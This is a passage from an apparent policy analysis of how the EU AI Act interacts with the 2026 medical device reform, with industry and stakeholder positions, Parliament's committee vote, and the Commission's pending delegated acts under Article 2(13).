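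Other opponents had already spoken out during the Omnibus negotiations. Hospital and doctors' associations signed the letter of 8 April asking legislators to keep Section A, and BEUC campaigned against exempting products. The German social insurers have a more general complaint about the reform, which is that there are still no reliable public data on how many devices manufacturers have withdrawn or where shortages have occurred (Deutsche Sozialversicherung, 2026). Without such data, it is hard to judge whether device law is too strict.

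Manufacturers see the AI Act as another layer on an already demanding device law. In a paper of 31 July, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK, 2026) write that the Act makes the rules for medical software more complex and leads to overlaps. BVMed, the German association of device manufacturers, wants any additional AI requirements "legally integrated into" device law. Regulatory experts at a November conference in Barcelona also called for a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

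BVMed's demand is close to the doctors' fallback position, since both would put the AI requirements into device law. They differ over how much of the AI Act device law should include. The machinery clause would be an obvious model for a compromise, but it leaves out Article 26, the part that matters most to the doctors.

### Where the device bill stands

Parliament's health committee had a draft report by early July 2026. The pharmaceutical industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomed many of its changes (*Medizinprodukte-Verordnung*, 2026). At the end of September, as the EU's health ministers met, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned them against a quiet "sector exit" from the AI Act alongside the medical device reform (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

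On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks. The warning suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B, though it may have changed the conditions.

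Parliament and the Council still have to agree on an identical text. The uncertainty affects manufacturers, notified bodies and the Commission. A body that assesses medical devices must decide by January 2028 whether to seek designation under the AI Act, though it would no longer need this for devices if they moved to Section B. The Commission's acts under Article 2(13) cover only Section A laws, so if it finishes its work on medical devices in summer 2027 and the bill passes soon afterwards, much of that work will be obsolete.

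### Toys, lifts and the rest

There is no comparable bill to move the other nine laws. The Commission cannot move them by delegated act either, because Article 2(13) lets it limit duties but not rewrite Annex I.

The Toy Safety Regulation of 2025 will replace the older directive from August 2030, two years after the AI requirements start to apply to toys. The later Omnibus left toys in Section A, but the Commission may have to make its comparison for toys twice, once with the old directive and again with the new regulation.

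A revision of general product law is more likely to reopen the question. In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the New Legislative Framework, the template that the Section A laws follow. Changing the template could alter the assessment procedures that the AI Act uses for lifts or radio equipment. It would not by itself move any law out of Section A, but it would give industry a new opportunity to ask for the transfers it failed to get in May. The device bill shows that a reform of product law can easily include an amendment to Annex I.

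### What has the Commission done since July?

There was little public sign of the acts under Article 2(13) by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a 16 November meeting of the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society groups advise on the Act. The Commission's AI Office reported there on enforcement, innovation, child protection and cybersecurity. The newsletter's summary of those updates does not mention product laws.

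The Commission could be working on the comparisons internally, and in early December eight months remained before 2 August 2027. But it has to consult national experts, and it normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment. It would need drafts ready by about June to adopt the acts by that date.
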